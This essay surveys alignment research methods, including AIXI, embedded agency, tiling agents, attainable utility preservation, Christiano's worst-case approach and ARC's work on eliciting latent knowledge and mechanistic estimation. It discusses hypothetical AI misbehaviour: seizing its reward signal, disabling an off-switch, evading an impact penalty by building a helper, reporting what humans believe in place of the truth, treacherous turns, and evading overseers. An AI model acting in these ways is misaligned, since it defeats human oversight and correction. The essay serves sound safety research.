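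Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the past, one of 3 bits and one of 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Going left earns a reward of 1 in the simpler world, going right earns 3 in the other, and each earns nothing otherwise. Left scores 1/8 = 0.125 and right scores 3/32 ≈ 0.094, so AIXI goes left. If the reward for going right were 5, right would score about 0.156, and AIXI would go right even though that is rewarded only in the less likely world.

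AIXI was the first complete specification of an agent of this kind, and it let people make precise claims about how such an agent would go wrong. Before AIXI, anyone who described a dangerous design could be told that nobody had that design in mind. AIXI follows a fixed formula for maximising a reward signal that it receives through a sensor. Critics can therefore argue from the formula that such an agent would take control of the signal, and of anything that might threaten it, regardless of what the people who set up the reward wanted.

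This shows that one way of building a powerful agent is dangerous, but not that alignment is hard, because a designer with unlimited computing power could write a different program. AIXI solves the problem of maximising reward in an unknown world, but nobody has an equally complete program for doing what people intend.

AIXI also leaves out the fact that a real agent is part of its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents inside their environment, calls agents like AIXI dualistic. AIXI is like someone playing a video game who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in their head. It is also uncomputable but considers only computable worlds, so it can't appear in any of its own hypotheses. A real agent is smaller than the world, is made of the same stuff, and can damage or rewrite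 itself. AIXI's rule does not represent the possibility that dropping an anvil on its own head would stop it from thinking.

More computing power doesn't fix this, and it can make things worse. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the problem with an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It takes the $10 by default, but first searches for a proof that taking the $5 would pay more. Suppose it found a proof that "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". It would then take the $5, which would make the statement true, because in logic an if-then claim about something that never happens counts as true. Since the agent knows its own source code, it can prove that a proof of the statement would make the statement true.

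Löb's theorem now applies. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5, while an agent that ran out of time would have taken the $10.

If the rule is changed so that the agent looks for short proofs first, it gets the $10 in this simple case. But the misleading proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer as the world gets harder to predict, so in a complicated world the agent finds them first. This supports Maxwell's worry that some failures appear only at scale. It also fits Wentworth's answer, since the problem comes from one way of making decisions, and a designer with unlimited computing power may choose another if they can find one. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how an agent should reason about actions it won't take.

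### Two ways to cheat

An unbounded solution can be worthless even if every line is correct, because the researcher may have simplified away the thing that confused them or hidden it in a term that nobody knows how to compute. Both mistakes are more likely when the paper was surprisingly easy to write.

The tiling agents problem shows how removing limits can simplify a problem away. The aim is to describe the simplest interesting agent that would, by its own reasoning, choose to build a successor with the same goals. Such agents could follow one another indefinitely, like tiles in a pattern. With unlimited computing power, the answer seems easy. The agent simulates exactly what the proposed successor would do and approves it if the results are good.

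This answer is uninformative because an agent can only simulate a successor smaller than itself, whereas people who worry about self-improving AI expect successors to be more capable. So the researchers also required the agent to approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do, much as a weaker chess player can expect a grandmaster to win without predicting the moves.

They then tried agents that reason in formal logic, in a world with known rules, and approve a successor only if they can prove that its actions will be good. The natural way to prove this is to argue that the successor acts only on what it has proved, and that what it proves is true. But if the successor uses the same axioms, the agent has to accept, for every statement, that if it is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent could then prove every statement, including false ones. To stay consistent,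 an agent can therefore give this kind of trust only to a successor with weaker axioms, so the axioms would get weaker with each generation.

Researchers spent about nine years on this problem using theory alone, and they turned the question of whether an AI can trust its successor into a theorem about which agents can't. But the obstacle might come from demanding proof. A developer who is 99.9% sure of a new system may never run into it, and an AI that reasons with probabilities may not either. Defenders of this work reply that anyone who believes this should show how probabilistic reasoning solves the problem, and some later work, including logical induction, tries to give reasoners a substitute for proof. The defenders' challenge is fair, but it doesn't show that any system people will build would have had the problem.

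A change to AIXI's formula can hide a difficulty without solving it. Suppose someone wants to let AIXI's actions affect its own hardware. They keep the old formula and add a term U, defined as the expected utility of every effect the agent has on its own thinking. U contains the whole problem, and nobody has said how to compute it. Although the new formula looks more general, it is no longer an unbounded solution, because nobody can write the program even for an infinite computer.

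### Attainable utility preservation

Alex Turner got the idea for attainable utility preservation (AUP) by relaxing a problem, then tested it in code. AUP is an impact measure, a penalty meant to stop an AI from causing large side effects without anyone having to list them.

In the spring of 2018 Turner had convinced himself that no clean impact measure was possible. Even if a magic function listed every side effect, somebody would still have to decide which ones to blame on the AI. An AI that penalised itself for every broken vase would try to stop people from breaking their own, while one that penalised itself only for what was technically its fault might blackmail someone into breaking the vase.

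That summer he realised at a library whiteboard that he didn't know what "impact" meant. After about an hour, with Shannon's chess program and AIXI in mind, he began dropping constraints. According to *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, neither unlimited computing power nor a perfect model of the world helped. Then he supposed he had a utility function that fully captured human preferences, and the answer was almost trivial. A bad impact is a fall in how much of that utility can still be achieved. Since nobody has such a function, he tried penalising changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals instead.

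Computing power was therefore the wrong limit to remove. The assumption that worked treated what many people consider the hardest part of alignment as solved, but it left open the question that confused Turner, which was what impact means. He needed a further idea to get back to a realistic problem, and the relaxed solution didn't guarantee that this idea would work. Turner also admits that he made the story neater than it was. His own equation confused him at first, and he needed weeks to see why it seemed to work.

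Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, set out the formula. The designer gives the agent a main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Then

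PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is.

For example, a robot might have three auxiliary goals, whose values are 10, 8 and 6 if it does nothing, so the scale is 24. It can earn a reward of 1 by shoving a crate into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it. The values become 4, 8 and 0, a total change of 12. With λ = 0.67, shoving the crate scores 1 − 0.67 × 12/24 = 0.665. A slower route around the crate earns 0.95 and leaves the values at 10, 7 and 6, a total change of 1. It scores 0.95 − 0.67 × 1/24 ≈ 0.92, so the robot goes around. With λ = 0.1, shoving the crate scores 0.950 and going around scores 0.946, so the robot shoves the crate.

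The formula penalises gains as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off could greatly increase its ability to achieve almost any goal by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, with randomly drawn auxiliary goals. They compared it with an ordinary reinforcement learner, versions of AUP that each changed one design choice, and relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises making states of the world harder to reach.

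| Test | What the agent should avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner | Ordinary learner |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing human | Ordinary learner |
| Correction | Disabling its off-switch | Ordinary learner, relative reachability, AUP without a world model, AUP that compares with the starting state, AUP that penalises only losses |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase for the reward, then putting it back to be destroyed | Relative reachability, AUP that compares with never having acted |
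| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a human | AUP that compares with the starting state |

The full version of AUP passed all five tests. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls it surprising that random goals, which carry no information about the correct one, produce cautious behaviour. The experiments used 30 random goals by default, but five were enough. This is probably because the abilities needed for different goals overlap. A wedged crate, for example, gets in the way of many plans, including ones the designers never thought of.

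In the off-switch test, the full version's success depended heavily on its perfect model of the world. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, each future step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. By the paper's calculation, disabling it now gives a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference of 1, which scaling reduces to 0.67 × 1/249 ≈ 0.003. The version without a world model made this one-step comparison and disabled the switch. The successful version looked nine steps ahead and compared staying on (250) with being off (0). The experimenters could give the agent a perfect model of a grid world, but nobody can give it one of the real world.

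Turner and others later tried AUP in SafeLife, a much larger and more chaotic game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which an agent has to finish a task without wrecking fragile patterns of cells that its reward doesn't mention. AUP needed only one random auxiliary goal to reduce the damage, though performance fell modestly. This is better evidence of transfer than the grid-world results, but the SafeLife agent is still very different from a system that might look for loopholes.

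In 2020 Turner looked for the loopholes himself by imagining an agent that could instantly compute the best plan for any goal. Suppose its auxiliary goal is to survive. It could build a machine that watches its behaviour and, if it starts pursuing survival, limits it to exactly the chance of survival it had before. The agent could then gain a great deal of power without changing its measured ability to survive. Turner proposed using the agent's main goal as the auxiliary one, so that any gain in its ability to achieve the main goal would also be a gain in the measured ability.

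Stuart Armstrong replied with a loophole that survived this change. The agent builds a helper that restrains it, so that the agent always has the same prospects whether it acts or does nothing. The penalty then stays at zero while the helper pursues the main goal unrestricted. Armstrong also showed how the agent could build the helper without incurring a penalty. If the agent finishes on time, the helper spends one turn restraining it before starting work, and if the agent pauses for a turn, the helper starts work at once. Either way they lose one turn, so continuing to build looks no different from doing nothing.

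Turner accepted that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can undermine AUP, but he didn't think this was fatal, because earlier problems that people had called fatal had turned out to come from design choices that could be fixed. He granted that this one had remained after all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder to fix.

One contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* doubted more generally that the approach would carry over to the real world. Impact measures might work well in toy models, but what counts as a bad side effect in the real world seems too complicated to capture. If capturing it takes as much human input as learning people's values, designers might as well learn the values. AUP partly avoids this problem by aiming only to prevent catastrophes. That aim is easier to specify, but AUP still has to hold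 up against loopholes like Armstrong's.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts AUP as one of five objectives, ranked so that the safety objectives always outweigh the agent's task. In 2022, Turner himself called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence, though he still thought it was cool that preserving a single random goal could make an agent cautious. He also wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier. He had become more pessimistic about several older approaches at once without finding a specific new objection to them, and suspected that he had previously been unwilling to admit how little hope he had for them. His verdict is therefore weaker evidence against AUP than it first appears.

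By 2024 he had a better reason, which was that AI had developed differently from what he expected in 2018. A robot that understands language well enough to know you want the room clean seems unlikely to smash your vases because you forgot to mention them, though it might still break one through clumsiness. He thought AUP could one day help train AI agents to check with someone before doing anything drastic, unless simply asking them to check proves to be enough.

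## Looking for a solution that works in every case

Turner and Armstrong tested AUP by imagining an agent that could exploit any loophole, although nobody had built one. Christiano holds every alignment algorithm to this kind of standard. The standard may be stricter than any real system needs, but a more demanding problem is sometimes easier to work on.

The Hungarian mathematician George Pólya described this in 1945 and called it the inventor's paradox. Suppose you have to add up the numbers from 1 to 99. You could do 98 additions. If you ask instead how to add up any such run of numbers, you start looking for a pattern, and notice that 1 + 99, 2 + 98 and so on up to 49 + 51 make 49 pairs of 100. The 50 in the middle has no partner, so the total is 4,900 + 50 = 4,950. The same idea gives a formula for the numbers from 1 to n:

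1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

Asking for a solution that works for every n helps because it rules out methods that only work when n is small, such as adding the numbers one at a time. It also lets you check your answer on easy cases. For n = 3, the formula gives 6, which is 1 + 2 + 3.

A stronger claim can also be easier to prove by induction, because you can assume more at each step. Suppose you want to show that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. The first few sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16. If you assume only that the sum so far is some square, you can't tell whether adding the next odd number will give another square. But if you assume that the sum is exactly n², adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

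Pólya added the condition that the ambitious plan must rest on "some vision of the things beyond those immediately present". Someone who demands a general formula without noticing the pairs only makes the sum harder.

### Christiano's loop

Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ways of preventing this depend on what neural networks happen to learn and how they generalise. He wants an algorithm that works however those facts turn out.

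So he proposes an algorithm and looks for a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI, or one too expensive to compete with AIs trained in the ordinary way. If he finds such a story, he revises the algorithm or drops it. If he doesn't, he specifies the algorithm in more detail, which usually makes a story easier to find. If an algorithm survived all this, he would implement it and see how it worked in practice.

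The stories can be strange, but they have to make sense. In one of them, an AI models the whole world atom by atom. Christiano noticed that this was impossible, because the AI's own computer would be part of the world it had to simulate. But the problem in the story remained when he gave the AI a coarser model built from concepts unfamiliar to people, so he kept the story and went back to working on the algorithm.

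He gives three reasons why this might be easier than predicting what real models will do. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often faster than working out how it will behave in practice, so he can iterate quickly. He can use simple or extreme toy cases, since the algorithm has to work in those too. And he doesn't need to know what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive.

One reader thought the first two reasons were misleading. The reader argued that accepting an algorithm requires ruling out every story, which probably takes the very understanding of its behaviour that you were trying to do without, and that methods which work on toy cases usually go on to fail on real ones. Christiano replied that his algorithms were still far from passing even the toy cases, so he could keep iterating quickly for some time, and that one which did pass would probably have the right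 basic structure. This is a reasonable answer about speed, but it means that the method helps much more with rejecting bad algorithms than with confirming a good one.

In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He based this largely on intuition and on how much his own thinking had progressed over ten years, and he said it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. He pointed out that theoretical computer scientists usually either solve a problem or learn why they can't. But they mostly work with precise definitions, and nobody has defined a "plausible story". Christiano answered that modern cryptography also began with stories about how someone might learn a secret, and that researchers only gradually developed formal definitions of security.

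### Eliciting latent knowledge

The best-known problem from this loop is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report the information it has, including information people can't check. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, cameras, and a machine-learning system that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. The system sometimes predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there and sometimes because someone will tamper with the cameras, and the owner wants to know which reason applies.

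An obvious scheme is to train a second network, a reporter, that reads the first one's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People label the examples they are sure about, and the developers train the reporter to give the same answers, hoping it generalises to examples people can't judge. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* illustrates the method with the counterexample of a reporter that works out what a human would believe and reports that.

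Suppose there are 1,000 labelled examples. If every label is correct, an honest reporter and one that imitates human answers both score 1,000, so training does not favour either. If tampering fooled the people who labelled ten of the examples, the honest reporter scores 990 and the imitator still scores 1,000. Adding harder examples can therefore make things worse, because people may mislabel them. When a thief later takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture on the screens, the honest reporter says the diamond is gone and the imitator says it is safe.

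The developers could then revise the scheme to favour simpler reporters, reasoning that an honest one only has to translate what the predictor knows, while an imitator needs a whole model of human belief. But the predictor might use concepts so unlike ours that translating them is more complex than imitating a person, in which case favouring simplicity would select the imitator. ARC's original ELK report went through a number of proposals, and ARC's researchers thought there was a real chance that one would work, but none did.

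They then turned to cases small enough to work through by hand. Let d mean that the diamond is in the vault, and let h₁ and h₂ mean that someone has hacked camera 1 or camera 2. Each camera shows a diamond if there is one or if someone has hacked that camera:

camera 1 = d OR h₁

camera 2 = d OR h₂.

A good reporter outputs d. A reporter that outputs "camera 1 AND camera 2" is bad, because it gives the wrong answer when a thief has hacked both. It's less clear whether one that outputs "d AND NOT h₁ AND NOT h₂" is good. It never misses a theft, but it wrongly reports the diamond missing whenever someone has hacked a camera and left the diamond alone.

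Now suppose that a single hack, h, fools both cameras, so that each shows "d OR h". If you swap d and h, the formulas stay the same. No method that uses only these formulas can tell the diamond from the hack, so this case has no solution. The researcher then has to look for facts about the vault that are missing from the formulas. For instance, a real diamond has a weight, and a hack might leave traces in a log file.

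### From questions to explanations

ARC's next idea was to stop asking the model questions and look for the reasons behind its predictions. Suppose you had an explanation of why the system normally predicts a picture of a diamond, and part of that explanation was that the diamond is actually there. If the system predicted the same picture on a new input for a different reason, you could flag the prediction even if you had no concept of camera hacking. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. When Filan interviewed the ARC researcher Mark Xu in 2023, they discussed the hope that it would give warning of a treacherous turn, in which a model that has behaved well starts acting against the people it works for.

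This requires a definition of an explanation. ARC modelled its idea of an explanation on the rough arguments mathematicians use when they don't have a proof. These arguments often treat two things as independent until someone finds a reason why they aren't. For example, near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were independently prime, both would be prime for about one n in 190. The true rate differs, partly because n and n + 2 are always both odd or both even, and a better argument corrects for that. Mathematicians are convinced by arguments of this kind that there are infinitely many such pairs of primes, although nobody has proved it.

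ARC wanted a formal language for such arguments that would also cover neural networks. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that a formal definition of an explanation and a way to verify one would turn finding explanations into a search problem with an objective that is easy to compute, though the search itself could still be hard.

ARC also wanted to use explanations to estimate the probability of very rare outputs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, reports discouraging early results from small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Methods that used the network's internals did better than naive sampling but worse than methods that treated the network as a black box. The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

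### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has had the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs at least as well as someone who runs it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple safety scheme in which developers build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for inputs that set it off, and train the model to stop producing those outputs. If catastrophes are very rare, random sampling will almost never find one, so the developers can't tell whether training is helping.

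Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. If someone knows from the structure of the network that the conditions are independent, they can estimate each one separately and multiply. This takes about 3 million runs and gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

Real networks will have far more complicated structure than this. ARC expects a full explanation to be about as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would have to process it.

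The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this is always possible. It holds that for every network architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every setting θ of the weights, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, with which G does the following for any tolerance ε:

- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
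- Its average error is no worse than that of sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

Here x is the random input and E_x is the average over it. If a network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25. With ε = 0.01, the estimator is allowed as much time as 10,000 runs of the network and a squared error of 0.000025, or a typical error of 0.005. The letter c is a randomly chosen context, which in effect makes each estimate the answer to a different question about the network. An earlier version left out c, so the explanation could simply state the answer.

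ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example shows the idea. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and the only available argument supports an average output of 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets a 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/1,024, or about 0.098, because there is no structural reason to expect the other 924 inputs to behave like the ones it tried. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should change its answer when it receives that explanation.

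Looking for a solution that works in every case makes sense if you are worried about a model that behaves well only when it is being tested, even though it looks unreasonable statistically. You can learn very little from a hundred good answers about what such a model will do elsewhere.

The principle covers every possible setting of the weights, so it is still a worst-case claim. In that form, it is only a claim that an explanation exists. A more useful version requires an algorithm that finds the explanation while the network is training, in about the same time as the training itself takes. That might double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

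### Small cases first

ARC's finished results concern much simpler problems. One is to take several directions chosen at random in space and estimate what fraction of all directions lie within 90 degrees of every one of them. With two directions, treating the two conditions as independent gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. That is correct if the directions are at right angles, but if they are 60 degrees apart the answer is 1/3. With many directions, the angles interact in complicated ways. ARC's algorithm adds one direction at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the region that remains. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* gives fairly general methods for this and related problems, including random logical formulas.

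ARC has also worked on random multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks with untrained weights where each layer feeds the next. For example, a single unit might pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If its input follows the standard bell curve, its average output can be calculated exactly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. ARC's algorithm does something similar to the exact calculation for whole networks, by carrying averages, variances and more complicated correlations from one layer to the next. In 2025 ARC had a sketch of a proof and experiments in which the algorithm was competitive with sampling. ARC has since started a public contest to improve on its algorithms for these networks.

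ARC has only partial results for trained networks, and these cover networks with two layers of weights, a very wide hidden layer, and training restricted to the second layer. The algorithm for random networks leaves out the most complicated correlations because they are usually small, but training can make them large. ARC can add the missing information to the explanation, but it was still looking for an efficient way to use it.

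So no finished result applies to a network that has learned anything. A random network has no latent knowledge to report or conceal. The results show that deduction can match sampling where there is hardly any structure to exploit, which is some evidence for the principle, but they don't show that anyone can find the structure in a trained model.

ARC's target is completely general, but its researchers work towards it from small cases. *How To Choose A Subproblem*, by one of them, suggests ways to start extending the algorithm for random networks to transformers, such as using averages alone and ignoring the other correlations, or trying a simpler architecture first. It also recommends looking early at the transformer's attention mechanism, where the attempt is most likely to fail. Its author spends much of the working day on "fact-finding about special cases of toy models".

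Pólya's paradox therefore applies more to ARC's choice of target than to its daily work. With the general principle, the researchers have a standard for success on a small case, which is to match sampling. They had no such standard when they were working on ELK. But they aren't solving the general problem first and then specialising, and if they ever prove the principle, they will probably have solved many special cases on the way.

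### The obstacles ARC lists

In a 2026 account of the agenda, one of ARC's researchers describes several gaps. ARC still needs a way to find the structure that training puts into a network and turn it into an explanation. It doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example, and the researcher thinks continued failure to do so would be a "huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on real-world data, or on what the finished system should be aligned to. It has mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection for now, because nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture.

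That last gap leaves the original ELK question open. Anomaly detection was supposed to distinguish a real diamond from a faked picture of one, but even an excellent estimate of how often the detector will fire is not much use if the model can fool the detector.

Cryptography poses another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If someone could hide a plan in a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it appears. This is Christiano's loop on a larger scale, since a counterexample to one plan has led to a revised plan that uses more information.

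David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, left very sceptical of its agenda. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to it. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he worries most about what he calls empirical regularities. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and nothing inside the network explains why they do. But if an explanation can include brute facts about the data, it might also include "the model behaves nicely when asked" as one, which would make the explanation useless for safety.

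He also worried about wasted effort. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory that connects them. An algorithm rewarded for good explanations could use up all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never used, before it found any deception.

A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that its plans had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to accept brute facts only about data from outside. It prefers simple facts, which counts against accepting "the model always behaves nicely", because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC would build a single explanation of the network's learned structure during training and leave unimportant details for the estimator to handle as it runs, so it would no longer have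 to decide what deserves explaining. These changes answer both worries reasonably well, but the researcher admits that they make the agenda look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps, which ARC hasn't completed.

Matolcsi's remaining worry is about explanations that appeal to goals. People often explain an event by saying that somebody competent wants it to happen. For example, there is food in the shops because it's the staff's job to put it there. But in the vault example, "the cameras will show a diamond because a capable AI wants them to" is true whether the AI guards the diamond or hacks the cameras. Explanations need some reasoning about goals, and he never understood which uses of it ARC would allow.

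Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes the agenda as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely right, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that explaining what a network does isn't much harder than training it. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His 2021 estimate of 25–50% isn't directly comparable, because it was for finding a strategy that looks good on paper, with no deadline.

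### When the search fails

The obvious objection is that requiring a solution to work even in the worst case may make the problem unsolvable, even if the real case is solvable. People routinely solve practical instances of problems that are intractable in the worst case, and Christiano accepts that his task may be impossible.

The counterexample shows only that a reporter trained on human labels could learn to imitate people. Honest reporting may nearly always be easier for real networks to learn, in which case Christiano's method has rejected an approach that works. He doubts that the messiness of real networks will prevent the failure, because he hasn't seen an alignment scheme that relies on it, and because a scheme that fails on simple kinds of thinking will probably fail on complicated ones too. That is a sensible guess, but experiments could test it, using the counterexample to decide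 what to look for.

What we can conclude from a failed search depends on how it ended. If the researchers ran out of ideas, as in the ELK report, we can conclude that the proposals they tried don't work in every case, and we have weak evidence that the problem is hard.

Researchers learn more if they find a specific case that no method could handle. For example, if a single hack can fool both cameras watching a diamond in a vault, any working method needs information that distinguishes the diamond from the hack. Christiano counts finding such a case as a second way for his research to succeed. The vault's owner could respond by installing a pressure sensor, without waiting for a general theory.

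An impossible case is evidence against a practical solution only if real systems can get into that situation and developers can't obtain the missing information. Researchers have to examine real systems to settle either point, because a proof about the formulas can't.

Christiano thinks that if ARC's current bet fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6–12 months. If its researchers still couldn't explain small trained networks by then, that would count against the hope that finding an explanation for a network is about as easy as training it. It wouldn't show that those networks have no explanations, or that developers can't align a model without one.

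## When practical constraints make the problem easier

A problem that nobody can solve in general may be easy in every case that comes up in practice. Practice-first researchers think alignment could be like this, in which case Christiano's worst-case method demands far more than anyone needs. The constraints they have in mind are limits on which situations arise, what the AI can do, and what counts as success. Limits on the designer, such as having less computing power, don't make the problem easier because they never let the designer do more. Idealised versions of alignment often remove both kinds of limit.

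### Fewer cases

Suppose a host has to divide 40 guests between two rooms while obeying a list of rules. There are 2⁴⁰ ways to divide them, or about 1.1 trillion, before applying the rules. This is a case of Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. For every known method of solving the general problem, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists.

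If every rule concerns only two guests, such as "Ana and Ben must be in different rooms", the problem is easy. The host puts Ana in the first room, so Ben must go in the second, which may determine where Carla goes, and so on. If this leads to a contradiction, she starts again with Ana in the second room, and if that fails too, no arrangement exists. If the chain ends without a contradiction, those guests can stay where they are, because every rule that mentions them is already satisfied. She needs at most two attempts per guest, or 80 in all.

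Once the host adds rules like "Ana, Ben and Carla must not all share a room", placing Ana no longer settles where anyone else goes, and the problem becomes as hard as general satisfiability. But a host whose rules all concern pairs can ignore this difficulty.

Theory helped here too, because it took a general theorem to identify which restrictions make the problem easy and which don't help at all. Thomas Schaefer proved that, for any fixed list of permitted kinds of rule, the resulting problem is either easy in this sense or as hard as the general one.

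Many practical problems have none of these easy forms, and computers solve them anyway. For example, engineers use satisfiability programs to check chip designs. Malik and Zhang (2009) report in *Boolean Satisfiability from Theoretical Hardness to Practical Success* that these programs could already solve problems with a million variables. Such a problem has 2^1,000,000 possible assignments, while a program might examine a billion points of the search in a day. The program guesses a value, follows the consequences, and when it reaches a contradiction, works out which guesses caused it. It then adds a rule that stops it from trying that combination again.

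Malik and Zhang explain this success by the "non-adversarial nature of practical instances". Engineers don't design chips to defeat the programs that check them. People can create hard cases deliberately, though, and in 2010 two researchers published small formulas that took the best programs far longer to solve than others of similar size. Programs that can also reason by counting may solve the same formulas very easily, so the difficulty depends on the method as well as on who chose the case.

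Unlike a bug in a chip, a misaligned AI might try to evade its overseers. It would then pick the cases they handle worst, so they would face something close to the worst case. Typical cases are therefore a poor guide to how such a system will behave, though they are a good guide to one that merely makes mistakes.

### Why the simplex method is fast

The simplex method is the standard example of an algorithm that does much better in practice than in the worst case. It solves linear programs, such as deciding how many chairs and tables a factory should make from limited wood and labour to earn the most money. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and if there is a best plan, there is one at a corner. The method starts at one corner and keeps moving along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better.

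In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a slightly squashed cube on which this goes badly. In two dimensions, the task might be to make x₂ as large as possible, given that

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1

x₁/4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − x₁/4.

The corners are (0, 0), (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and (0, 1). An edge connects the first corner to the last, which is the best. But if the method always changes the first variable that helps, it visits all four, because each corner is a little better than the one before. In d dimensions it visits all 2^d corners. With 50 dimensions, that is about 1.1 quadrillion, although a single step would have been enough. On real problems, however, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

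Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed an explanation. They let an adversary choose the worst problem, add a little random noise to its numbers, and ask how long the method then takes on average:

smoothed cost(n, σ) = max over x of E[cost(x + σ‖x‖g)].

Here x is any problem of size n, ‖x‖ measures how large its numbers are, g is random noise and σ sets the amount of noise. As σ shrinks to zero, this becomes the worst-case running time. When σ is very large, the noise outweighs the adversary's choice of x and the problem is effectively random. Spielman and Teng proved that for a version of the simplex method, this running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/σ. So you would have to be unlucky to encounter one of the very slow cases.

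Their first bound grew as σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶ for d variables and n constraints. With ten constraints, n⁸⁶ alone is 10⁸⁶. The best bound in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) grows as σ^(−1/2)·d^(11/4)·(log n)^(7/4). With 50 variables, 100 constraints and σ = 0.01, this comes to about 7 million steps, ignoring a constant factor.

The proofs are sound, but they may not explain why the method is fast on real problems. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most real linear programs are nonzero, whereas the proofs add noise to every entry, including the zeros. If you add noise only to the nonzero entries, the Klee–Minty cube still takes exponentially many steps under one common rule for choosing edges. Real data also doesn't behave as if it were noisy. In one well-known test problem, independent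 changes of 0.1% to the awkward-looking numbers in a constraint made the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average.

To learn how software implements the simplex method, Bach and colleagues read implementation textbooks, manuals and source code, and interviewed developers. They found that good programs rescale their inputs, accept tiny violations of the constraints, and sometimes shift the limits slightly on purpose, all of which theoretical descriptions tend to leave out. Under assumptions based on these features, they proved that a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time on average.

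Practitioners were right to rely on the simplex method for decades before anyone could explain its speed. But people keep applying it to new kinds of problem. They can't tell from its long record of success whether it will be fast on those too unless they know which feature of the old problems, or of the software, made it fast.

### Turner's small environments

Alex Turner, who invented attainable utility preservation, also made progress by considering fewer cases. In 2019 he wanted to explain instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as money or staying switched on. According to *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, he made no progress while he thought about arbitrary computable environments. He then drew a few states on a whiteboard with arrows between them and asked himself why he thought most agents would go one way.

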